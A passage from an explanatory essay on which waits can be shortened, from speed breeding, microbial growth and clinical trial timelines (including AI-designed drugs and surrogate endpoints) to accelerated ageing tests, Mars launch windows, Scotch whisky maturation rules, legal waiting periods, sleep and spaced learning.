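Wheat breeders have had more success. In 2018, researchers from Australia and Britain described a method called *speed breeding*, which produces up to six generations of spring wheat a year instead of the two or three usual in a glasshouse. They gave the plants 22 hours of light a day, which made them flower sooner and gave them more energy for growth. They also harvested the seed before it was fully ripe, then dried it and sowed the next generation.

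After crossing two varieties, breeders often grow around six generations to obtain plants that breed true. This takes two to three years in an ordinary glasshouse, but one year with speed breeding under lamps. Winter wheat gains less from the method because it needs several weeks of cold before it will flower. Breeders then have to test the new variety in fields over several seasons, and lamps cannot speed up these tests.

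Speed breeding suits breeders because they mainly want the next generation of plants, so a little seed from each plant is enough as long as it germinates. A farmer needs tonnes of grain, which would sell for less than the cost of the lighting.

Laboratory microbes divide much faster than human cells. McCarty gives a doubling time of about 20 minutes for *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, and 9.4 minutes for *Vibrio natriegens*, a species from a salt marsh in Georgia. Turning one cell into about 17 million requires 24 doublings, which would take eight hours for *E. coli*, under four hours for *Vibrio* and 24 days for human cells.

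McCarty argues that a 20-minute doubling time is not necessarily a physical limit for *E. coli*, and suggests breeding faster strains or giving the bacterium a smaller genome, which would take less time to copy. The smaller genome might help less than it seems, because *E. coli* already starts new copies of its genome before the earlier ones are finished, much like the women whose pregnancies overlap. This lets it double in 20 minutes even though each copy takes about 40.

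Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, set a firmer limit. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can join roughly 20 a second, so it takes about six minutes to build the protein for another ribosome. Since a cell also needs many other proteins, *Vibrio* is probably fairly close to the fastest doubling that ribosomes of this kind allow.

Faster-growing microbes would shorten only some laboratory work. According to McCarty, most experiments in molecular biology require cloning DNA, which takes up to a week. Researchers copy the DNA, paste it into loops and insert the loops into living cells, and each step takes several hours to a day. McCarty estimates that *E. coli* that grew twice as fast, or a method that needed no living cells, could save a day or two. He also hopes simulated cells will eventually replace some experiments.

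Some of the delay has little to do with biology. In *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*, Malina complains that outside laboratories can take days to quote a price, and that customers may need to send several emails to find out where their samples are. One company now sequences small loops of DNA overnight for $15. But Malina estimates that a full cycle of drug experiments in mice still takes two to four weeks or more, partly because the animals need time to respond.

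### Which durations could change

Diffusion through tissue and the speed at which ribosomes join amino acids physically limit how fast an organism can grow. An organism can work around the diffusion limit by growing blood vessels, and evolution or engineering might make ribosomes slightly faster, but no amount of effort removes either limit. Some tissues must also form before others. This constraint is less absolute because the order differs between body plans, but much of it is probably unavoidable for an animal with a backbone.

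The pace of human development is a product of evolution, not a physical limit. Mouse cells do much the same things more than twice as fast, at nearly the same temperature and with very similar molecules. Speeding up human cells in a dish would be useful because human neurons can take months to mature, which delays research on brain diseases and would also delay treatments that use such cells. Diaz-Cuadros and colleagues name both the research and the treatments as possible uses of their work.

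The case against speeding up human pregnancy is strong. The most obvious benefit would be a pregnancy a few weeks shorter, and the child would bear most of the risk. A faster pregnancy might also produce a smaller brain. Rayon and colleagues note that the brain's progenitor cells multiply for different lengths of time in different primate species, and that this accounts for at least some of the difference in brain size.

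## Why do some results have to be waited for?

Some projects exist to find out what happens later. A surgeon who wants to know how many patients are alive five years after an operation has to wait five years. A company that makes artificial hips has to wait ten years to see ten years of wear, unless it finds a way to speed up the wear itself. Side effects can take even longer to appear. Until 1971, doctors in the United States gave many pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to try to prevent miscarriages. Some of the daughters developed a rare vaginal cancer, mostly in their teens and early twenties, which nobody could have discovered by examining them as babies.

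Researchers plan and record drug trials in detail, so it is fairly easy to see how long they wait for patients' bodies and how long they wait for other people.

### Where a trial's time goes

Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives typical lengths from the US Food and Drug Administration. Phase 1 checks safety and dose in 20 to 100 people and takes several months. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients and takes several months to two years. Phase 3 compares the drug with an alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years.

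Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, has just begun a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. The company expects to enrol 320 patients and treat each for 52 weeks, according to its announcement, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). The first patient took the drug in September, two months after the announcement. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if things go well (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Each patient's treatment accounts for only one of those years.

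The table shows how 42 months might divide up. The set-up time, the treatment time and the total fit Insilico's announcements, but the other figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Kind of time | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics approval, contracts, preparing hospitals | Queue and stipulated | 2 |
| Recruiting, until the last patient joins | Mostly queue | 13 |
| Treating and following the last patient | Process | 12 |
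| Checking data, analysis, writing the application | Mostly thinking | 5 |
| Regulator's review | Thinking, queue and stipulated | 10 |
| Total | | 42 |

The approval process for starting a drug trial depends heavily on the country. In the United States, a company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time must apply to the FDA and wait up to 30 days, and it also needs an ethics board's approval. The geneticist Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, prefers the Australian system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only notifies the regulator. In what she describes as informal interviews, people in the industry told her that Australian sites start about twice as fast.

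Recruitment is slow mainly because each hospital has few suitable patients and limited staff to enrol them. Adding hospitals to the trial usually helps, but for a very rare disease there may not be enough patients anywhere. The treatment year is process time, because the disease has to progress in the untreated patients before researchers can tell whether the drug slows it. The exact length of 52 weeks is partly a convention, like testing concrete at 28 days.

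Most of the thinking happens in the last two stages. AI could probably do much of the analysis and writing in days, though someone would still have to get missing records from hospitals. The FDA normally aims to decide within ten months of accepting an application for a new drug, or six if the drug has priority. In 2025 it began offering some companies a decision in one to two months, which suggests that reading an application never required ten months.

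### Waiting for 300 fractures

Many trials end after a certain number of events instead of on a certain date. Suppose that researchers testing a bone drug need 300 fractures and that 2% of participants break a bone each year. The time they need is:

time = fractures needed / (participants × yearly fracture rate)

With 10,000 people there are 200 fractures a year, so the trial takes 1.5 years. With 20,000 people it takes nine months. In both cases the researchers collect 15,000 person-years of observation, which takes less time when they watch more people at once.

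That calculation assumes everyone joins on the first day. If the researchers can recruit only 10,000 people a year, a trial of 10,000 has just 100 fractures in its first year and takes two years in all. Continuing to recruit towards 20,000 would save only about three months, because most of the extra people would join too late to contribute much.

Adding participants also doesn't help a trial detect an effect that hasn't started. If a drug begins to prevent fractures only in its third year, a nine-month trial will miss the benefit whether it has 20,000 participants or 20 million. The larger trial would collect 15 million person-years of data, all from the first nine months of treatment.

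Harms can also take years to appear. Bisphosphonates, the most common drugs for osteoporosis (brittle bones), can cause an unusual fracture of the thigh bone, mostly in people who have taken them for more than three years. The first bisphosphonate for osteoporosis went on sale in the United States in 1995, and the FDA added a warning about these fractures in 2010. The fractures are also rare, so researchers needed many patients and many years to be confident about them.

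The number of fractures a trial needs depends on how well the drug works. If r is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate on a placebo, a standard approximation is:

fractures needed ≈ 42 / (ln r)²

The number 42 is for a trial with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, a 5% chance of a false alarm, and half the participants in each group. The table is for a trial in which 2.4% of people on the placebo break a bone each year and all 10,000 participants start together.

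| Reduction in fractures | Fractures needed | Time with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,800 | 17 years |
| 31% | 300 | 18 months |
| 50% | 88 | 6 months |
| 70% | 29 | 10 weeks |

Real osteoporosis trials take much longer than the 18 months in the example. Teslo reports that Phase 3 trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Part of the reason is that effective drugs already exist, and a company that has to beat one of them instead of a placebo may be looking for a difference closer to the table's first row. Some fractures are also rarer than the example assumes, particularly broken hips, which matter most to patients.

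### Would better drugs make trials faster?

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Amodei that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would become much faster than people are used to, but not infinitely fast. Patel then asked him to suppose trials took a year. Teslo's essay responding to this exchange attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the transcript it is Patel's.

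Later in the interview, Amodei said he expects AI to find drugs that work so clearly and safely that they will not need a regulatory system built for drugs that "barely work and often have serious side effects". He also worries that AI will discover drugs faster than regulators can process them.

Teslo thinks this confuses how likely a trial is to succeed with how long it takes. About 10% of drugs that enter trials currently reach patients, and AI might raise that considerably. But even if a drug is certain to work, researchers have to recruit patients, get the drug to hospitals and wait while it acts in people's bodies.

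Teslo's main evidence is osteoporosis. Researchers can reproduce the disease well in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. Phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of about 57.8% across all diseases. But companies have been slow to develop such drugs, and only two remain in late-stage trials. Teslo attributes this to the size and cost of the trials.

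This shows that trials can stay slow even when companies are good at choosing drugs. It is less convincing as a reply about the drugs Amodei has in mind, because a drug can be very likely to work and still be only slightly better than its rivals, whereas he is imagining much larger effects, which take fewer events to detect. By the approximation above, a trial could show in ten weeks that a drug prevented 70% of fractures. A reply published by Asimov Press goes further, arguing that if a drug made every patient with some chronic disease healthy within months, by every available measure, researchers probably wouldn't need 15 years of studies to show that it worked.

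In many large trials, an independent committee reviews the results at agreed points and can recommend stopping early if the benefit is already overwhelming. Teslo acknowledges this in a footnote but doesn't consider it a general solution.

Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib supports her caution. Merck tested it in about 16,000 women, and in 2012 the committee recommended stopping the trial because the drug was clearly preventing fractures, having roughly halved the number of broken hips. Merck kept following the women, found that the drug also raised their risk of stroke by about a third, and abandoned it in 2016. The harm took longer to establish than the benefit because it was a modest increase in something already fairly common among older women, while the effect on fractures was large enough to show up early.

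Drug regulators also have an agreed minimum for safety data on medicines that people will take for a long time. Under a 1994 international guideline, companies should have treated at least 1,500 people, including at least 100 for a year. If Patel's one-year trial were for such a drug, it would be about as short as the guideline allows, not counting the time needed to recruit participants. Regulators could change the guideline to accept shorter treatment, but then nobody would know what the drug does after a year of use.

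Amodei is therefore probably right that much better drugs could prove their benefits much sooner, and Teslo is right that this would do little to reveal late harms sooner or shorten the rest of the schedule. Both want lighter regulation. Teslo's other objection may matter more for the next few years. Developers train most AI systems for drug design on data from animals and from cells in dishes, and she argues that nobody will be able to predict a drug's success with near certainty without far more data from people. Those data come from trials, so drugs can improve only as fast as researchers can run trials.

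### Measuring something sooner

A *surrogate endpoint* is an early measurement that regulators accept in place of the outcome that matters. The most familiar example is blood pressure: regulators can approve a drug that lowers it without a trial long enough to count strokes and heart attacks. For osteoporosis, the natural candidate is bone density, measured by a scan. A good drug increases it noticeably within a year or two, and a trial of a few hundred people is enough to show the change.

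A treatment that increases bone density does not always prevent fractures. In 1990, Riggs and colleagues reported a four-year trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Fluoride increased the density of the lower spine by 35%, but the new bone was weak. The treatment did not significantly reduce spine fractures, and women taking it had about three times as many fractures elsewhere as women on the placebo.

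Something doctors measure can also track a disease without helping to cause it. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood. But PSA doesn't drive the cancer, so a drug that lowers it may not help patients live longer.

To check a surrogate, researchers need trials that recorded both the early measurement and the eventual outcome, so someone has to wait for the outcome at least once. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to have bone density qualified as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. Many companies had already run the long trials, and she blames most of the delay on scattered data, a lack of funding and a slow, opaque regulatory process. Every company can use an accepted surrogate, so no single company has much reason to pay to get one qualified.

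Since 1992, the FDA has also been able to approve drugs for serious diseases on the basis of a surrogate that is only reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The wait then comes after the drug goes on sale, which is good for patients if the drug works. In 2008 the FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed the growth of tumours. Later trials did not show that it helped patients live longer, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

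### Vaccines in a hurry

Moderna and US government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, a few days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, the 30,000-person Phase 3 trial began on 27 July, and the FDA authorised it on 18 December, eleven months after the design was settled.

The vaccines were still developed far faster than usual, because companies overlapped steps they normally do one after another. They prepared large trials before the small ones had finished, and regulators read results as they arrived. Governments paid for factories to start production before anyone knew which vaccines worked. These changes removed much of the queueing and nearly all the pauses while companies decided whether to spend more money.

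The trials also produced results quickly because the virus was spreading widely. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled over 43,000 people and had their main result after 170 of them caught Covid-19, less than four months after Phase 3 began. Only eight of the 170 had received the vaccine. With a rarer disease, the same trial might have taken years. Participants still had to wait three or four weeks between doses. The FDA also asked for at least two months of follow-up after the second dose for half the participants, because most serious reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks.

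Overlapping the steps is expensive when a vaccine fails, and few drugs are urgent enough for a government to take that risk. The German company CureVac tested its first Covid-19 vaccine in about 40,000 people and found it only 48% effective. By then the European Union had ordered 225 million doses. The company withdrew the vaccine in 2021.

Even these large trials did not reveal that the vaccines occasionally inflame the heart, which happened to roughly one in 10,000 young men, usually within a week of the second dose. A much larger trial could have found this without running longer. The trials also couldn't show how well the vaccines would protect people a year later, because measuring that meant waiting a year, however many volunteers took part.

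Researchers can avoid waiting for people to catch a disease by deliberately infecting volunteers in a *challenge trial*. In 2016, the FDA approved a cholera vaccine called Vaxchora based on a trial with fewer than 200 volunteers. They drank cholera bacteria either ten days or three months after vaccination, and the vaccine was about 90% effective in the first group and 80% in the second. An ordinary trial might have needed thousands of people in a place with regular outbreaks. But the researchers still had to wait three months to find out how well the vaccine protected people after that long.

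Deliberately infecting people is acceptable only when doctors can reliably treat the disease or it is mild in those who volunteer. Volunteers are therefore usually healthy young adults, whose results may not apply to older people. Preparation also takes time. British researchers infected their first volunteers with the Covid-19 virus in March 2021, after growing a suitable batch of it and getting ethical approval. By then several vaccines were already in use.

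### Ageing materials in an oven

Companies that make sterile packaging for medical equipment need to know whether a package will still be sealed after two years on a shelf. They keep samples in a warm chamber, where the reactions that degrade plastic and glue run faster, as the Arrhenius equation predicts. A common rule of thumb is that these reactions run twice as fast for every 10°C increase. Packaging that would normally sit at 25°C should then age eight times as fast at 55°C, so two years of ageing should take 91 days.

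The result is sensitive to that assumption. If the reactions actually speed up by a factor of 1.8 for every ten degrees, the same 91 days represent less than 18 months. Higher temperatures would save more time, but they can melt or soften a material that would never melt on a shelf, causing the sample to fail in a way it wouldn't in storage. Manufacturers therefore usually keep other samples at room temperature for the full two years. They can start selling based on the quick test and check its result later against these samples.

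Speeding up wear is simpler in principle. People with an artificial hip take very roughly a million steps a year on it. A machine that makes one step per second can do that many in about 12 days, and ten years' worth in about four months.

But a machine tests only the conditions its users think of. In the 2000s, surgeons gave many patients artificial hips with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. The standard tests kept the ball and cup well aligned, and wear was low. In some patients, the cup sat at a steeper angle, so the ball pressed on its edge and wore away much more metal. DePuy recalled one such model in 2010, when patient data showed that about one in eight needed replacing within five years.

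### How long trials steer research

Waiting also affects which treatments companies try to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials with results published in 2011. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread, and it followed patients for about 13 months and took three years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, which most men survive for many years. It followed patients for about nine years and took 18 years in all. A company paid for the short trial, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

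A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file for one before they begin trials. An 18-year trial would leave at most two years of protected sales, or about seven with the longest extension the law allows, so companies have less reason to run one. Companies may also be too impatient for distant profits in general. Budish and colleagues could not tell which of the two reasons matters more.

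They tested the idea by combining a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for American patients. They divided cancers into 201 groups by type and by how far they had spread, and used each group's survival rate as a measure of how long a trial would need to be. Cancers that had spread widely had a five-year survival rate of about 10% and nearly 12,000 trials, while those that had not spread had a rate of about 70% and just over 6,000 trials. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Groups with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials.

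This might instead be because early cancers are scientifically harder to treat, or because patients close to death want new drugs more. To rule out these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted blood cell counts and similar measurements as surrogate endpoints. The FDA approved 92% of drugs for these cancers on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers. Among the blood cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers also had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate.

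The 112% refers to the number of trials, many of them publicly funded, though Teslo and the think tank IFP both describe it as extra private investment. It could also partly reflect how easy blood is to sample. That is a less plausible explanation for the other result, since blood is as easy to sample in a mild leukaemia as in a deadly one. Budish and colleagues also found that privately funded trials fell more steeply than public ones as survival increased, which suggests that companies avoid long trials more than society would want.

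Patients seem to have been affected too. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the milder and the deadlier blood cancers, but for other cancers it improved mostly among the deadlier ones. Heidi Williams's *What inventions are we missing?* (2019) estimates that this gap amounts to an average of 1.07 years of life lost per patient. That comes to 890,000 years for Americans diagnosed in 2003, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year. The estimate is rough because it assumes that shorter trials would have helped other cancers as much as they seem to have helped blood cancers.

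### AI-designed drugs in late-stage trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI-discovered drug is debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Doctors can see whether a psoriasis patient's skin has improved, and the main results of the Phase 3 trials came after 16 weeks of treatment. The first candidate to get this far therefore treats a disease in which results appear quickly, which fits Teslo's argument.

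AI seems to help with the early stages. Santoro (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in Phase 1, compared with a historical average of about half. But in Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, their success rate was about 40%, much the same as for other drugs. The analysts estimated that AI roughly doubles a molecule's overall chance of reaching the market, from 5–10% to 9–18%. That estimate is based on a small sample, and it assumes ordinary success rates in Phase 3 because hardly any AI-designed drugs had got that far.

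There have also been prominent failures. A drug for the nerve disease ALS from Verge Genomics did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, dropped its leading drug in 2025. A mid-stage trial had found it safe but produced little evidence that it worked (Rogelberg, 2025, *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive*).

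A large supply of promising molecules could lengthen the queue for trials. Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* repeats a story from Ben Liu, who runs a company that uses AI to speed up trials. He offered a pharmaceutical company a drug, and it told him it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. Liu has an obvious interest in telling this story, but much of the money does go to Phase 3 trials. Santoro puts the average cost of a Phase 1 trial at about $4 million, while a Phase 3 trial costs at least $20 million and often far more.

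Rentosertib is the clearest example so far of AI speeding up one part of the work. Insilico says it went from choosing a biological target to having a molecule ready for safety tests in about 18 months, a step that traditionally takes four to six years. In Phase 2, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, an encouraging result from a small trial. The company announced the molecule in early 2021 and took another five and a half years to reach Phase 3. If Xu's estimate is right, approval will come in 2029 or 2030, eight or nine years after Insilico finished designing the drug.

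## Which goals have a duration or a date written into them?

A drug trial is slow partly because the disease progresses slowly, so a drug with a larger effect can shorten the trial. A string quartet may take 45 minutes to perform because the music is that long. Other goals have to wait for a date, for a rule to allow them, or for people to rest, learn or make up their minds. Some of these waits are much easier to get around than others, though all can look equally fixed.

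### A quartet and a ten-year record

In *Performing Arts* (1966), the economists William Baumol and William Bowen argued that the technology of live performance leaves little room for saving labour. New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* quotes their example of a 45-minute Schubert quartet, which takes four players a total of three hours of work. Musicians can play a movement slightly faster or leave out a repeat, but playing the whole piece in half the time would give the audience a different performance, and adding musicians wouldn't shorten it. Live music therefore tends to become more expensive relative to manufactured goods, which need less and less labour.

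Technology has saved plenty of time outside the performance itself. Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold* quotes a 2012 book in which Baumol himself makes this point, using Mozart's travels as an example. Mozart took about six days to travel from Vienna to Frankfurt in 1790, and the train now takes under seven hours. Recordings let millions of people hear one performance, but each of them still listens for 45 minutes.

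The minutes a piece of music takes to play matter only to someone who wants to hear it. A student who needs to know the key of the slow movement can look at the score, and software can analyse a recording in seconds.

A ten-year record of reliability also contains its duration, though people who ask for one often want something else. Suppose a hospital needs a backup generator that will last ten years. It wants confidence about the future, and a manufacturer can provide some of that by testing many generators at once. If failures are equally likely at any age, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rate × machine-years), which falls to 5% when the exponent reaches 3. So after a test with no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is:

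failure rate ≈ 3 / (number of machines × years)

One generator that has run for ten years without failing shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3 a year, or about one failure every three years. If a thousand generators run for one year without failing, the rate is probably below 0.003 a year. But, like a short drug trial with many patients, the larger test can't reveal problems that start only after the first year.

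The manufacturer could also offer a ten-year guarantee on the day it sells the generator. Many buyers accept a guarantee in place of a record, because it compensates them if the machine fails. But a guarantee doesn't help a company that wants to advertise ten years without a failure.

### Waiting for Mars

Earth goes round the Sun in about 365.25 days and Mars in 687. Earth therefore moves about 0.986 degrees a day and Mars 0.524, so Earth gains 0.462 degrees a day. It gains a full lap of 360 degrees in about 780 days, which is how often the two planets return to the same alignment. The same calculation in terms of the periods is:

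1/S = 1/365.25 − 1/687

where S is the number of days between alignments. The website Solar Views gives actual intervals of 765 to 810 days. They vary because the orbits aren't perfect circles, and each planet moves faster when it is nearer the Sun.

Spacecraft bound for Mars usually leave when Earth and Mars are close to a particular alignment, because this saves fuel. According to Astronomy (2018), the path that needs the least energy takes seven to nine months, and the planets are in the best position for it only every 26 months. This path is half of an ellipse that touches both planets' orbits. Its average distance from the Sun is about 1.26 times Earth's, so by Kepler's third law a full circuit would take 1.26^1.5, or about 1.42 years, and half of one takes about 259 days. Mars moves 136 degrees in that time and the craft travels 180 degrees, so to meet Mars, the craft must leave when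 Mars is about 44 degrees ahead of Earth.

A more powerful rocket can leave earlier or later, or arrive sooner, because it doesn't have to take the path that uses the least fuel. With enough fuel, it could leave on any day of the year. Nothing can make the alignment happen sooner, but a traveller needs it only because fuel is heavy and expensive.

Faster thinking can occasionally save a lot of time when a launch window is close. In December 2015, NASA postponed its InSight Mars lander because the vacuum container around one of its instruments leaked. The launch moved from March 2016 to May 2018, the next good date. Working slightly faster can save 26 months if a team would otherwise miss such a window by a week, but it saves nothing if the team is already on time.

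The planets' positions also interrupt communication. JPL's *Geometry of Mars Solar Conjunction* (2013) explains that Mars passes almost directly behind the Sun about every 26 months, and that NASA then stops sending commands to its spacecraft there because the Sun could corrupt the signals. A relay satellite stationed well to one side of the Sun could prevent this interruption.

The Sun's faint outer atmosphere is easiest to see during a total eclipse, which lasts a few minutes and happens somewhere on Earth about every 18 months. The European Space Agency's Proba-3 mission, launched in December 2024, creates artificial eclipses lasting up to six hours by flying one satellite about 150 metres in front of another. Scientists can use these to study the Sun without waiting for a natural eclipse, but a tourist who wants to see the sky go dark still has to wait for one.

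A harvest depends on the season because crops need warmth and light. A greenhouse with heating and lamps supplies both, so a grower can pick tomatoes in January, but the plants still take two or three months to go from planted seedling to first fruit. Shops can avoid that wait too, by importing fruit from the other hemisphere or by keeping autumn apples for months in cold rooms with little oxygen. Wheat farmers, who can't afford lamps, may lose most of a year if they miss the sowing season.

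### Three years in oak

The UK's *Scotch Whisky Regulations 2009* require a spirit to mature in Scotland for at least three years, in oak casks of no more than 700 litres, before it can become Scotch. Nobody may make any other kind of whisky in Scotland. Any age on the label must be in years and refer to the youngest whisky in the bottle.

In the cask, the spirit picks up compounds from the wood, oxygen seeps in and sets off reactions, and some of the harsher substances evaporate or stick to the cask. Distillers have long tried to improve or speed up this process. Cardin and colleagues (2025), in *Long-chain esters in the spotlight*, mention more than 5,100 patents on whisky aroma and ageing since 1866, most of which came to nothing.

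Cardin and colleagues tested a recent attempt, the Jensen Reactor. It circulates new spirit past pieces of oak at 62 to 65°C, with ultrasound and regular bursts of oxygen. They compared spirits that had spent 8 to 15 days in the reactor with whiskies aged for 4 to 40 years.

| Compounds | Typical aroma | After 8 to 15 days in the reactor | After years in a cask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most medium-chain esters | Fruity | Increased | Increased |
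| Ethyl acetate | Solvent | Fell to about 25–33 mg per litre | 120 mg per litre or more in long-aged whisky |
| Whisky lactone, from oak | Coconut | Rose 1.7 to 4.5 times, but generally stayed low | Higher |
| Long-chain esters | Waxy | Changed little | Fell in rye, mostly rose in barley |

The reactor's spirit doesn't match a cask whisky of any particular age, so the reactor isn't simply running the cask's chemistry faster. The fruity compounds rose quickly, the coconut one lagged behind and ethyl acetate fell. The drop in ethyl acetate might even improve the drink, since that compound smells of solvent. But the team analysed only 15 samples and didn't run a taste test, and two of the authors hold the patent on the process.

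Others report closer matches. Cummings, in *The Analytical Scientist*, described a malt that the American company Lost Spirits aged for six days. Its chemical fingerprint was said to be identical to that of a traditionally aged malt, which is hard to believe given the differences Cardin and colleagues found, although the reactors differed. *The Science of Aging*, a 2025 review, cites experiments in which ultrasound gave brandy and sugarcane spirit an aroma and taste similar to those from long ageing. Warmth alone seems less effective. According to *The Influence of Wood-Derived Compounds on the Quality of Alcoholic Beverages* (2026), warmer storage extracts more from the wood and speeds up some reactions, but doesn't necessarily produce a more mature whisky.

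A distiller can probably make a pleasant drink in two weeks. Blind tastings could show whether experts would mistake it for a 15-year-old whisky, but there is little evidence so far.

Spirit kept in a steel reactor for three years couldn't be Scotch, even if it were a perfect copy, because the regulations specify the production method. The Scotch Whisky Association (2025), which represents producers, says the law is meant to protect the reputation of the traditional product. The law firm Osborne Clarke adds that it also aims to protect consumers from misleading practices and prevent unfair competition. Other countries have similar rules. Monash Lens' *Can you make a 10-year malt whisky in weeks?* (2017) reports that Deviant Distillery in Australia may not call its rapidly aged spirit whisky, because it hasn't aged for two years. The distillery can still sell the drink under another name,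 which is enough for a customer who only cares about the taste.

The three-year minimum began as a wartime measure against drunkenness, not as a way to protect quality. According to Hansard (1915), the record of debates in the British Parliament, the Attorney-General, Sir John Simon, introduced it and blamed much of the trouble on cheap new spirits. Ronald McNeill, who opposed the bill, replied that a Royal Commission had looked into this in 1909 and found no proof that age made whisky less toxic, only that it improved the taste.

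According to Smith's *Coming of age*, James Stevenson of the whisky company John Walker & Sons proposed a minimum age for whisky and persuaded the minister David Lloyd George to accept it instead of higher taxes. Large firms with stocks of old whisky benefited, while smaller rivals went out of business.

### Which required waits are useful?

Some waits are required because the delay itself is meant to help. Most American states that make people wait a few days to buy a handgun do so partly to let anger or despair pass. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin estimated in 2017 that such laws reduce gun homicides by about 17%, and gun suicides by a smaller amount. They compared states before and after changes in the law, so other differences may have affected the estimate. But if the estimate is roughly right, a faster background check would not make the wait unnecessary.

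Cooling-off periods for shoppers serve a similar purpose with less inconvenience. In Britain and the European Union, people who buy something online usually have 14 days to change their minds. They can use the goods in the meantime, so the rule delays only when the sale becomes final. Divorcing couples in England and Wales, however, must normally wait at least 20 weeks between applying and asking for the first of two court orders, partly to give them time to reflect. For a couple who separated years ago, the wait probably achieves very little.

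Public comment periods are harder to classify. American agencies often give people 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation. People need part of that time to read and think about a document that may run to hundreds of pages, and AI could make that part much shorter. But people also have to hear about the proposal, and a trade union or a small charity may need to consult its members before it replies. Cutting the period to three days would mostly exclude people who weren't already following the issue.

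Other waits are left over from older methods. Until 1995, buyers and sellers of American shares had five business days to exchange the money and the shares, which made sense when couriers carried paper certificates. Regulators have since cut this to three days, then two, and in May 2024 to one, though computers had removed most of the reason for the wait long before the rule changed.

A useful check is to ask what would go wrong if the wait were half as long. If the only problem is that offices would have to work faster, then more staff or better software can shorten the wait.

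### Sleep, practice and trust

People's need for sleep also limits how fast things can go. Most adults need at least seven hours a night, and nobody else can do their sleeping for them. A 2003 study by Van Dongen and colleagues restricted healthy adults to four or six hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, their attention lapsed about as often as that of people who had gone one or two whole nights without sleep, yet they felt only slightly sleepy. A few people with rare gene variants seem to manage on about six hours, so the usual requirement may not be a fundamental limit, but no drug yet gives everyone else the same ability.

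Learning takes hours of practice, and how people spread those hours out also seems to matter. In *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, Mawson and Kang (2025) combined 22 reports covering more than 3,000 students. The reports compared students who studied the material in one block with students who spent the same total time but returned to it after at least a day. Those who spaced their practice remembered more, by 0.54 standard deviations, so a typical student in that group would outscore about 70% of those who crammed. Returning after a gap may force students to recall what they learned before, and people may also pay less attention to something they have just read.

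The best gap between study sessions depends on how long someone needs to remember the material. Mawson and Kang cite research that puts it at 10 to 20% of that period, which is about a day for a test in a week and five to ten weeks for material that must be remembered for a year. A faster reader would finish each session sooner but would still benefit from waiting before the next. A student can study other subjects in the meantime.

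Spacing is an advantage, though, not a minimum. Someone in a hurry can cram and make up for some of the loss by studying for longer. The evidence from outside Mawson and Kang's review is also mixed:

- *Surgery and technical skill decay* (2025) finds that spaced training helps surgeons retain skills, but most of the experiments had fewer than 25 people in each group. In one of them, four weekly sessions worked as well as four monthly ones, which suggests that the longer schedule was unnecessary.
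- *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals* (2024) reports a smaller benefit of 0.38 standard deviations for online courses, from only two experiments.
- *Retrieval practice enhances learning in real primary school settings* (2025) found almost no difference, with average scores of 44.6% for pupils who studied in one block and 45.9% for those who spread it out. In another part of the experiment, pupils who tested themselves scored 67.7%, compared with 41.3% for those who only reread the material.

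The last result is encouraging for people who want to learn faster, because testing oneself takes no extra days. Good teaching, whether from a person or an AI tutor, could shorten learning considerably before it reached any limit on how fast memories form. Nobody knows where that limit is for large skills. The US Foreign Service Institute allows about 2,200 class hours over 88 weeks for an English speaker to learn Japanese. At 16 hours a day, those classes would fit into 20 weeks, but few students would probably learn as much.

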